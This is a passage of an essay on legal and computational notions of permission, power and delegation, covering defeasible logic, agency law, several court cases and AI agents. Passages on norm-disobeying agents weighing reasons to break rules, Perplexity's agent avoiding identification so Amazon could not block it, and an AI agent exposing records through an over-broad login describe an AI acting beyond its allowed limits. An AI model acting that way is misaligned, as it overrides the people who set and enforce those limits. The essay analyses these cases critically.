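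"Counts as" covers more than legal power. *Legal Power*, an article on how to define the concept, points out that theft also depends on an institution, because there is no theft without ownership, but nobody has a legal power to steal. Taking someone's bicycle counts as theft and changes what the thief must do, much as signing a warrant changes what the officer may do. This objection seems right. Gardner's point about promises may supply what is missing. A warrant takes effect partly because the justice meant to issue one, whereas the thief has to return the bicycle whether or not he meant to take on that duty.

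### Able, permitted and empowered

Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, built these ideas into a program for NetBill, a system for buying and selling digital information online. For each agent and action, the program records separately whether the agent is able to do it, whether the agent is permitted to do it, and whether doing it would have its official effect. Events such as joining or leaving a role change these records.

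Their clearest example comes from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids a priest to marry a couple when only one partner belongs to its religion, unless both promise to raise their children in it. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid but the church may punish him, because he had the power to marry them but not the permission. Jones and Sergot add that a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony has the power to marry a couple but not the ability. According to *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, people who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers under canon law but are no longer permitted to use them.

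NetBill can produce the opposite case, permission without power. Under one version of its rules, a merchant has the power to make a binding offer only to a customer who has asked for one, but is permitted to send a customer up to ten unsolicited offers. The customer cannot create a contract by accepting one of these. A customer whose connection has failed may have both the permission and the power to accept an offer, but be unable to do so. A court clerk is able to sign a warrant form, but has no power to issue a warrant and presumably no permission to act as if they did.

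Sileno and colleagues observe that computer systems generally treat permission and power as the same thing. If a database administrator does not grant a user permission to delete a table, the user's command to delete it has no effect. This is sensible for a database but would work badly for a church, which may want to punish a priest for conducting a wedding without permission while still recognising the marriage as valid.

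### Delegation

Jones and Sergot's framework can express delegation as another counts-as rule. In a university department, for example, a secretary's signature may count as the signature of the head of department:

E(secretary) signed(d) ⇒ₛ E(head) signed(d)

If the head's signature on an expense claim approves it, the secretary's signature does too, by the principle that allows chains. The secretary does not become head or gain the head's other powers, and the head can still sign. The head probably has to answer for the claim, since the formula describes the head as having signed it.

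The other rules determine whether the secretary can pass the power on. Suppose the department, thinking only of parcels, decides that a temp's signature counts as the secretary's. By the same principle, the temp can now approve expenses. To prevent this, the department would have to limit each rule to certain documents, or the logician would have to give up the principle.

Delegating a permission is different from delegating a power. A warrant permits an officer to search but does not empower her to permit anyone else to, so she cannot authorise her neighbour to search in her place. The justice has the power to permit the search but may have no permission to carry it out herself. People can therefore authorise acts they are not permitted to perform themselves. Someone who passes on a permission she received needs a stricter limit, because otherwise she could grant more than she received.

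The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that agents based on language models have made delegation an urgent problem for access control. It uses Marc Stiegler's list of requirements for sharing, which include that people can pass on only part of a permission, delegate a permission that was delegated to them, and revoke what they have delegated.

When a role is revoked, acts its holder has already performed may or may not remain in effect. In the program by Artikis and Sergot, a customer can accept an offer only while the merchant still holds the role of merchant, so outstanding offers lapse when he leaves, but a contract lasts until some event ends it. Anyone who formalises warrants has to decide whether a warrant lapses like an offer or continues like a contract when the justice who signed it retires.

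### Rules that give way to other rules

In ordinary logic, "nobody may search a home" contradicts "Ann may search this home". Defeasible logic lets people keep a general rule alongside its exceptions, and uses priorities to settle which rule prevails. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, developed a version that covers permissions. It has three ingredients:

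- Facts, such as "Ann is an officer".
- Rules, written "conditions ⇒ O q" or "conditions ⇒ P q", which normally make q obligatory or permitted when the conditions hold.
- A priority relation, where r2 > r1 means that r2 prevails if the two rules conflict.

One of their examples is an Australian consumer credit law. One rule forbids credit activities, and another permits them for anyone with a licence and takes priority over the ban.

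To derive a permission from the rules, a program has to establish three things. (This leaves out some details.)

1. The facts do not already include a duty not to do the act.
2. Some rule that permits the act applies, meaning that all its conditions hold.
3. Every rule that forbids the act either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule that does.

The test for a ban is similar. An applicable permissive rule blocks the ban unless a stronger rule imposing the ban defeats it. The time these calculations take grows in proportion to the size of the rulebook, so they are practical even for long rulebooks.

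### Weak and strong permission

This logic can express von Wright's distinction between weak and strong permission exactly. An act is weakly permitted if the program fails to derive a ban on it. It is strongly permitted if a permissive rule supports it and passes the test above.

A gap in the rules can be enough to create a weak permission. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency, but neither rule has priority. When an ambulance arrives, the program can derive neither a ban nor a duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) reports that grounded semantics, a cautious method for deciding which arguments to accept, does not support weak permission when two obligations conflict. Two equally strong arguments that attack each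 other both remain undecided, so the method never concludes that neither duty holds. Governatori and Rotolo propose a different semantics to fix this.

A weak permission cannot override a prohibition, because it exists only where no prohibition holds. If a council bans ball games in a park, the weak permission to play there ends, and there is no permissive rule to rank above the ban. A strong permission comes from a rule, and that rule can have priority over a prohibition.

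A strong permission can also matter before any prohibition exists. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's observation that a lower authority can no longer prohibit something once a higher authority has permitted it. They also define a "dynamic" permission, which covers anything whose prohibition would take away an explicit permission. If the law explicitly permits adults to vote, then unemployed people have a dynamic permission to vote, because banning them from voting would stop unemployed adults from voting. Sileno and colleagues add that explicit permissions often come with a duty on others not to interfere. A formal system needs a separate rule for that duty, since permitting an officer to search does not by itself forbid the householder from barring the door.

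The terms "strong permission" and "weak permission" are not entirely standard. In *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, Shi (2024) defines a permission to achieve something as strong if every action that would achieve it is permitted, and weak if at least one is. A warrant is presumably a weak permission, since it permits some ways of searching a house but not others, such as demolishing it.

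### The warrant in symbols

Suppose Ann is a police officer who wants to search number 12, and she has a document w. Leaving aside consent, emergencies and other complications, the rules are:

- r1: Home(h) ⇒ O¬Search(x, h)
- r2: Officer(x), Valid(w), Names(w, h) ⇒ P Search(x, h)
- r2 > r1

Rule r1 forbids anyone to search a home. Rule r2 permits an officer to search the home named in a valid warrant, and it outranks r1. The language in Governatori and colleagues has no variables, so r1 and r2 are each shorthand for many rules, one for every combination of person, document and home.

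If the warrant is valid and names number 12, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Home(12) is a fact, so r1 applies and supports O¬Search(Ann, 12).
2. Officer(Ann), Valid(w) and Names(w, 12) are facts, so r2 applies and supports P Search(Ann, 12).
3. The only rule against the search is r1, and r2 outranks it, so P Search(Ann, 12) follows.
4. O¬Search(Ann, 12) does not follow, because r2 applies and no stronger rule defeats it.

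The other cases each lack one of the facts that r2 needs:

| Case | Missing fact | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has a valid warrant for number 12 | None | P Search(Ann, 12) |
| Ann has a forged warrant for number 12 | Valid(w) | O¬Search(Ann, 12) |
| Ann has a valid warrant for number 14 | Names(w, 12) | O¬Search(Ann, 12) |
| Bob, a private person, has a genuine warrant for number 12 | Officer(Bob) | O¬Search(Bob, 12) |

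In the last three cases, r2 does not apply to the search of number 12, so no rule conflicts with r1 and the ban follows. Ann's warrant for number 14 still permits her to search number 14. The forged warrant fails because the forger's signature does not count as issuing a warrant. Rules in this system can only conclude that something is obligatory or permitted, so whether a warrant is valid has to be settled before they are applied, and a plain statement such as Valid(w) has to be among the facts.

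The result also depends on the priority. Without r2 > r1, both rules would apply to Ann's valid warrant. Rule r2 would block the ban and r1 would block the strong permission, so the search would be only weakly permitted, like the ambulance's entry into the park. A robot officer that did anything not forbidden would go ahead with the search, while one that needed explicit permission would refuse.

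### When agents break the rules anyway

The Australian credit law also sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units for acting without a licence. Governatori and colleagues write the ban and the penalty as a single chain. On their interpretation, someone who breaks the first part of a chain but carries out the second has still complied, but to a lower degree. This makes sense for a customer who pays an invoice late with interest, but it seems wrong for an officer who searches a house illegally and then pays compensation.

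*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AAMAS conference, proposes keeping a breach on record even if the sanction is later waived or reduced. It separates the norms from the policy for enforcing them. The institution first determines which norms applied to an event and whether the agent broke any. If the agent offers a justification, the institution checks that it is relevant, fits the agent's account and does not conflict with reliable evidence. If the justification passes and the policy allows, the institution waives or reduces the sanction without changing the norm. Each event therefore gets one of three statuses: compliant, breached, or breached and waived.

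For example, a driverless taxi might break a speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The institution would record the breach and waive the fine. If the taxi sped only to arrive sooner, the institution would impose the fine and consider whether to improve its monitoring. It would sanction activists who openly post banned images in protest, but would log the protest as a reason to review the rule. It would sanction a car owner who always speeds to show that he can afford the fines, without reviewing the rule. The institution would often respond more mildly if an agent broke a norm by accident and had a valid excuse.

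"Justified" has a weaker meaning here than in criminal law. The taxi with the sick passenger still sped without permission, and the institution only waives the fine, which is closer to how the law treats an excuse. A defeasible rule permitting taxis to speed in an emergency would make the trip lawful, and the taxi's software could derive this before speeding up. With a waiver, the software has to predict what the institution will accept. The proposal is also untested, and Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that it implicitly assumes an infallible institution and has no procedure for appeals.

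They suggest that an agent add up weighted reasons to decide whether to disobey. In their example, an agent compares openly posting a banned image with obeying the ban, and concludes by 5 points to 4 that it must post. If avoiding suspension from the platform were worth one more point, posting would still be acceptable but no longer required. The theory does not determine how many points avoiding suspension should be worth.

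An operator could avoid these problems by making violations impossible, which is much easier in software than on a road. Slavkovik and colleagues object that designers can foresee every situation only in small, controlled environments, and that taking away people's ability to break rules can violate their rights and make society less safe.

*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, by Singh and Singh, supports a similar view with case law. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the mooring. A dock that automatically released unauthorised boats would have caused the same harm as the employee did.

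But letting agents decide when to break rules is dangerous too. Singh and Singh include the values of an agent's user among the possible reasons for breaking a norm. Their example is a car that drives at night with its headlights off so that nosy neighbours do not notice when its occupant comes and goes. Pedestrians would probably be safer if the car could not turn its headlights off. Hard limits seem best where a wrong exception could do irreversible harm and good exceptions are very rare. In many other cases, something like the hospital's break-glass control is a better compromise because it gives the doctor access and leaves a record for someone to review.

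### Where the facts and priorities come from

The logic can derive the right verdict only if someone has entered the right facts. If a clerk records a forged warrant as valid, Ann's derivation still works, and the program permits the search. If the clerk forgets to record a genuine warrant, r2 does not apply, and the program forbids a lawful search. Establishing what the law forbids sometimes also takes an official decision. Governatori and Rotolo write in *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure* that in criminal trials even a weak permission requires a judge's determination.

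Someone also has to decide which rules take priority. Governatori and colleagues let any rule outrank any other, and their consistency results require only that the rankings not form a circle. Ranking r1 above r2 would therefore be as consistent as the reverse, even though it would make every warrant useless. Lawyers rank rules by maxims such as "a specific rule beats a general one" and "a higher authority's rule beats a lower authority's". These two maxims conflict when the lower authority's rule is more specific.

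Judges can sometimes avoid the ranking. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe an example from a real court case, in which a statute bans dogs from certain premises but a higher principle protects blind people's guide dogs. A judge usually may not amend the statute, but may conclude that a fair legislator would not have meant "dog" to include guide dogs. The statute and the principle then no longer conflict. A programmer could add this interpretation as another counts-as rule, but only after someone with the authority to interpret the statute had adopted it.

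## Real, apparent and mistaken authority

In the warrant example, the program could look up whether Ann's warrant was valid. People who act on an authorisation often have weaker evidence, such as a letter, a job title or someone's word, and sometimes nobody with authority has agreed to the act.

In the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, the principal is the person or body an agent acts for. Suppose an American hospital employs Ruth as its purchasing manager. The hospital is the principal and Ruth is its agent. If the hospital tells her to order twenty beds, she has actual authority to order them. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, an agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to act as she does.

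Apparent authority depends instead on what an outsider reasonably believes, and the belief must come from something the principal said or did. Suppose the hospital privately tells Ruth not to spend more than $10,000 without approval, and she then orders $30,000 worth of beds from a supplier that doesn't know about the limit. The hospital has paid for Ruth's large orders for years, so it has to pay for the beds. In Hohfeld's terms, Ruth had the power to bind the hospital to this order but no permission to use it, like the priest who conducts a forbidden but valid wedding.

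A stranger who phones the supplier and says he buys for the hospital has made a bare claim of authority. The hospital owes nothing, however convincing he is, because it did nothing to make the supplier believe him.

Apparent authority puts the loss on the party that created the false impression, so it can't bind anyone else. For example, the hospital's conduct can't give Ruth apparent authority to sell the bank next door. This limit matters in criminal cases, because the victim has usually done nothing to make the offender look authorised.

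### The break-in at the psychiatrist's office

In September 1971, Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez helped burgle the Beverly Hills office of Lewis Fielding, a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Howard Hunt, who recruited Barker and Martinez, worked for a White House unit under John Ehrlichman, an assistant to President Nixon. Barker had worked under Hunt years earlier, when Hunt was a CIA officer preparing the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Hunt presented the burglary as a matter of national security, but nobody had a warrant.

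The trial judge told the jury that a mistake about the legality of the search was no defence, and the jury convicted Barker and Martinez of conspiring to violate Fielding's constitutional rights. In *United States v. Barker* (1976), the D.C. Circuit reversed the convictions by two votes to one and ordered a new trial. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey (1976), who called the two men "footsoldiers", would have allowed a defence to private people who reasonably rely on an official's apparent authority. The two men would have to show facts that made it reasonable to rely on Hunt, and a legal theory on which Hunt could actually have had that authority. For the facts, they could point to Hunt's White House position. The theory was that the President could authorise some searches without a warrant to protect national security. Wilkey compared the men to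 a bystander who helps a police officer make an arrest that turns out to be unlawful. The bystander cannot check the officer's grounds first, and the law encourages people to help.

Judge Robert Merhige relied on an exception for people who follow an official's interpretation of the law. He thought a jury could find that Ehrlichman had said or implied that the break-in was legal, and that Hunt had passed this on. Merhige was therefore concerned with whether the government seemed to have said that the law allowed the search, rather than with Wilkey's question of whether Hunt seemed able to authorise it. Merhige's reason looks weaker on these facts, because the Model Penal Code's version of the exception requires an official statement from someone responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in question. Ehrlichman advised the President on domestic policy, and the men had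 heard his supposed opinion only second-hand.

Judge Harold Leventhal (1976) dissented because he thought the facts the men alleged did not fit any established exception to the rule that a mistake of law is no defence. The men said they had acted out of patriotism, but he noted that the trial judge had already considered this by giving them only probation.

Barker and Martinez had raised the same defence in an earlier appeal over the 1972 Watergate burglary. The court did not decide the point, but Chief Judge David Bazelon (1975) wrote that it raised fundamental questions about criminal responsibility. The defence is difficult partly because a mistake about authority can be a mistake of fact, of law or of both. Whether the White House may order a burglary is a question of law, but whether Hunt worked for the White House is a question of fact, like whether a suspect really stole the goods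 in her bag, and courts are fairly lenient about reasonable mistakes of fact.

An obvious objection to Wilkey's defence is that it lets officials license crimes by appearing to have a power they lack. An official with no authority to order a burglary could still recruit burglars, because they would expect his position to protect them. The more senior the official, the more reasonable it would be to rely on his apparent authority, so people like Fielding would be least safe from the most powerful officials.

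Wilkey's defence does not protect the official, though. On the same day, the same court upheld Ehrlichman's own conviction for the break-in. The defence also did not make the search lawful, so in criminal-law terms it works as an excuse rather than a justification. Fielding had done nothing to suggest that Hunt could let people into his office, so Fielding would have been entitled to throw them out.

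But an excuse still makes recruits easier to find. Wilkey's comparison with the bystander also seems weak, because a bystander has seconds to decide and can usually see a uniform. Barker and Martinez travelled across the country for a planned burglary and had time to ask who had approved it. Leventhal seems to have been right about them, even if a narrower defence should protect the bystander.

### The courthouse in Adel

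Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn were penetration testers, people whom an organisation pays to try to break into its own systems or buildings. They worked for Coalfire, a company that the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired to test its security. On September 11, 2019, they set off an alarm inside the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the testers showed them their authorisation papers.

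According to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a press release Diaz (2026) issued after the case ended, six law enforcement officials had told the men they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports Leonard's position that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorise such a test.

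The building belonged to the county, but the state's courts worked in it. The Judicial Branch could clearly let Coalfire attack the courts' computer systems, but it may not have had the power to let anyone break into the county's building. Similarly, a tenant may invite guests but not necessarily let them test the landlord's locks. Under agency law, the state's contract could not by itself create apparent authority over county property, because the appearance of authority has to come from the county. But the county did let the courts operate there, and an outsider could reasonably conclude that the courts controlled the building. Leonard's claim was not obviously right either, since an elected board of supervisors normally manages an Iowa county's property.

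The contract caused a separate dispute over scope. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) maintains that the Judicial Branch authorised physical testing at five locations. But SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes a press release in which the Judicial Branch said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. These statements may be compatible, because the written rules for the test allowed lock-picking, and a client could agree to that without thinking of it as forced entry. The documents were also inconsistent about whether testing could take place at night.

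The men had the right role, and the state had actually decided to hire them. But the state's authority over the building remained doubtful, as did the scope of what it had agreed to.

Even if the state had no authority, the burglary charge looks wrong. In Iowa, burglary requires an intent to commit a felony, an assault or a theft inside, but the testers went in to check security. Their belief that they had permission helped to show that they had not committed burglary. Barker and Martinez could not make this argument, because they intended to search Fielding's files and were mistaken, at most, about whether they were allowed to.

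In October 2019, prosecutors reduced the charges to criminal trespass. Coalfire's chief executive refused to call this a win (McAndrew, 2019, *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*). Prosecutors later dropped the case. The two men then sued for wrongful arrest and defamation (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). They settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026.

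The settlement cannot establish that De Mercurio and Wynn's work was authorised, although they regard it as confirmation that it was. No court seems to have ruled on who could authorise the entry. Leonard continued to insist that their actions were illegal. Even if he was right about the state's authority, he could still have been wrong to arrest them, because an arrest depends on what the officers had reason to believe that night, and other officers had already seen the papers and been satisfied.

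### The confused deputy

Computer programs often have the opposite problem. They have real permission for what they do, but it was given to them for another purpose. Norm Hardy, a software engineer, described the classic example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The program was a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, and it ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

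1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Engineers changed the compiler so that it also recorded statistics about its use, in a file in SYSX. To make this work, they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Ordinary users had no such permission.
3. The company's billing file was in the same directory.
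4. A user ran the compiler and gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX, found that it could, and opened the file.
6. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The operating system applied its rule correctly, and the compiler did what the user asked. The user had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler had permission only because the engineers wanted it to record statistics.

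The compiler had authority from two sources. It could write to the user's files because the user had run it, and to files in SYSX because the engineers had allowed it. When it opened a file, it supplied only a name, and the system accepted authority from either source. It could not specify that a particular write should rest on the user's authority alone. Pacheco's operator for acting in a role makes the same distinction. The compiler was permitted to overwrite the billing file as Tymshare's record-keeper but not as the user's assistant, and the operating system did not record which role it was acting in.

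Tymshare could have blocked the compiler from writing debugging output to the billing file, but somebody would have had to make a list of every other protected file and keep it up to date. It would have been better for the compiler to check the user's permissions before each write, but one forgotten check would bring the problem back, and permissions can change between the check and the write.

Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a particular object and gives its holder permission to use it. *Confused Deputy*, lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, uses the example of a file descriptor, a handle to one open file or directory. With capabilities, the user would open the debugging file herself and pass the handle to the compiler. She could not pass on a handle to the billing file, because the operating system would check her permissions and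 refuse to open it. The compiler would have its own handle for the statistics file.

In the slides' version, the compiler's job includes updating the billing file. This case is harder because the compiler can't do its job without access to that file. Capabilities still solve the problem, because the compiler uses its own handle to update the bills and the user's handle to write the debugging output, so it never has to work out which permission applies.

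An AI agent can make the same mistake as the compiler. Suppose a hospital gives its assistant a login that opens every record, because doctors need that access. A discharge clerk asks the assistant to summarise everything in a patient's file, including the psychiatric notes. The database checks the assistant's login and supplies the notes, though it would have refused the clerk's own login. The software around the model could prevent this by giving the model a handle for each request that opens only what the person asking may see.

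This works less well for a language model than for a compiler. If one conversation contains material from both the doctor's handle and the clerk's, the model can repeat to the clerk what it read for the doctor, because the handles control what it can open, not what it writes afterwards. The hospital would have to keep the doctor's and the clerk's conversations separate. Handles also don't show whether the doctor is merely curious, or settle whose instructions the model should follow. AI developers try to settle the second question with their own rules.

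### The customer's permission and Amazon's

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for a customer who has logged in. Amazon objects to this even though the customer wants the Assistant there. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in the line of text that browsers send to websites, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon (2025) sent a letter in October 2025 demanding that Perplexity stop, and complained that this evasion interfered with its efforts to manage security risks.

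Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*).

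Like the friend who asked the nurse to look up test results, a customer can waive only the duties owed to her. She cannot release Perplexity from its duties to Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on a similar distinction in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared this to borrowing the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arriving at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can eject the visitor even though the friend gave him permission to use the box.

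On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted Chesney's order. It did not hold that the customer's permission was enough. Instead, it held that Perplexity was probably not the one entering Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the court reached this conclusion:

- The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one with access.
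- Comet runs on the customer's own computer, and that computer requests pages from Amazon.
- The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly.
- The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the customer, with the Assistant's help.

The court also invoked the rule that judges should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court worried Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. It decided only what "access" meant on the evidence it had, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways.

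Calling the Assistant a tool fits the traditional law of agency, in which a computer program cannot be an agent because it is only an instrument of its user. But the Assistant has two users. The customer chooses the task, and Perplexity's servers work out the steps. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a company that did more for its users might at some point become the one with access, and that the court did not say where that point is. He also asks what this means for customers, who might be breaking Amazon's rules if they are the ones accessing it.

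In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon gives a customer permission to use her account and can try to limit that permission to shopping without an agent. The customer's permission to the Assistant is therefore not permission from Amazon. Under the August ruling, the hacking law does not require Perplexity to have its own permission, but the customer may still break her contract with Amazon by using the Assistant.

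There is a good case for making agents identify themselves, since Amazon cannot set different limits for people and agents if it cannot tell them apart. But a large shop could use this requirement to shut out any agent that compares its prices with a rival's. The court was sympathetic to this worry, writing that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Hardy's approach suggests a compromise in which customers could get a separate login for an agent, perhaps one that can search and fill a basket but not pay. The login would show Amazon when an agent was acting and let the customer know what the agent could do. But Amazon would have to offer it, and so far Amazon has preferred to keep out agents it has not approved.

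According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case. On September 10, the court denied Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on evidence about which computer did what.

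The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

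## What role an AI agent holds and whose word it takes

In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the shopping Assistant as the customer's tool, and a tool has no role of its own. But companies often describe their AI agents as tutors, assistants or colleagues. If a hospital put an agent in charge of its records desk, people might reasonably ask whether the agent had a clerk's role and permissions.

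### Holding an office and doing its work

The most direct argument that it had not comes from Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*. Miller, a philosopher, allows that robots can fill simple "organisational" roles, which are just positions in a structure of coordinated tasks. Two robots could lift a piano onto a truck together, and a robot that did such work every day in a warehouse would have a role of this kind. He thinks that "institutional" roles, such as doctor, teacher or police officer, are different:

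1. An institutional role consists partly of rights and duties, such as a police officer's right to arrest offenders.
2. Many of these are also moral rights and duties. They come from the good that the institution exists to provide, such as security, and from moral limits, such as the ban on killing innocent people.
3. Only a moral agent can have such rights and duties, meaning one that can recognise moral considerations and act for their sake.
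4. Existing robots are not moral agents, because they have no consciousness or emotions and do not care about anyone.
5. Existing robots therefore cannot hold institutional roles.

The third premise seems the most doubtful. A doctor who cares nothing for her patients is still a doctor, and a bank can be the executor of a will even though it has no feelings. Miller could answer that the doctor is at least capable of caring, and that people with consciences make the bank's decisions. The second premise also limits the conclusion, since the argument would not apply to a role whose duties are not moral.

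Miller also argues that people in institutional roles help decide what the institution's aims mean in practice. "Winning the war" did not obviously mean dropping atomic bombs on Japan until people in many roles decided that it did. He says robots only choose means to aims that people have given them, and he doubts that software trained on past cases could handle anything so new. The doubt about novelty is weaker now that language models solve many problems that have no close precedent. The point about aims may still hold, partly because developers try to make it true. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, a model may pursue only goals that its instructions entail.

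Even if Miller is right, an agent can do much of a role's work without holding the role. A secretary whose signature counts as the head of department's does not become the head, and an agent can fetch a record for the treating doctor without becoming a doctor. Permission in Hohfeld's sense is the absence of a duty not to act, so an agent that cannot have duties would be permitted to do anything. That doesn't help a hospital, which needs to know which people may use the agent, and for what.

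Some acts cannot be delegated to an agent because they need the office-holder's own decision. An agent could draft search warrants, but a justice of the peace who signed every draft unread would not be deciding anything. Somebody also has to bear the duties that the agent cannot. If a hospital's agent sends a record to the wrong address, the hospital has to answer for it.

### What people expect of an AI in a human role

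People may treat an agent as if it held a role, whatever philosophers conclude. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) starts from research on relationships between people, which sorts their expectations into four functions: care, transaction (keeping track of benefits given and received), hierarchy and mating. In one study, a representative sample of Americans expected a great deal of care between siblings but little transaction or hierarchy.

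Such ratings predicted how other people judged particular acts. These people thought refusing a reasonable order was worse in relationships with strong hierarchy, like an employee's with a boss, and ignoring someone's emotional needs was worse between friends. The ratings predicted these judgments better than social closeness or genetic relatedness did.

There is much less evidence about AI. Reinecke and colleagues cite a finding that people may act as though AI systems have desires, for example for money, while denying that the systems have them. They propose asking people to rate AI colleagues, assistants, teachers and companions on the same four functions. Researchers would then test whether the ratings predict what a new group thinks of particular behaviour, such as an AI companion teasing a sad user.

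The role a company gives its AI product could matter for permissions because it may affect what users tell the product. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that people might reveal more to an AI they see as a friend than to one they see as a colleague, in which case the company might need stricter data protection. Similarly, someone who sees a chatbot as a legal adviser might expect it to keep a secret.

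### The defendant who consulted Claude

Bradley Heppner, an American executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a criminal investigation. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on possible defenses. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege over them.

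Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim. Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, knew of no earlier case on the question. He found that at least two elements of the privilege were missing:

- **A lawyer.** Claude is not one. Rakoff held that the privilege requires a trusting human relationship with a licensed professional, who owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them. This was enough to decide the case.
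- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used both for training, and might disclose them to others, including government authorities.
- **The purpose of getting legal advice.** Rakoff found this closer, because Heppner's lawyers said he had wanted material for talking to them. But they had not told him to use Claude, so the question became whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

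Rakoff's first reason resembles Miller's argument, since both imply that an AI cannot have a professional's duties. Rakoff's version is more secure, because Claude has no licence to lose whether or not a machine can be conscious or care about anyone. The third reason looks weakest. Part of the evidence for it was Claude's answer when prosecutors asked whether it could give legal advice, but people can seek advice from a source that says it cannot give any.

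Heppner could not make the documents privileged by passing them to his lawyers afterwards. He also lost the privilege in anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into Claude. Rakoff refused him the separate protection for "work product", material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation, because his lawyers had not asked for the reports.

The result might have been different if they had. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have functioned like a trained professional who acts as a lawyer's agent, and the privilege can cover such people. This is the same idea as the secretary's signature, since Claude would have been working under a lawyer's role without becoming a lawyer.

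Commentators who accept the result describe Claude differently. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* compares Heppner's chats to a Google search, while the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* treats the AI as a party to the conversation. Heppner's privilege claim fails under either description, because Claude was not his lawyer and, as Rakoff pointed out, using software is not privileged in itself.

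In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege too. The question is a good objection to the reasoning about confidentiality, because a translation service may also keep what people type. It is a weaker objection to the first reason, because a translator carries messages between a client and a lawyer, and no lawyer took part in Heppner's conversations with Claude.

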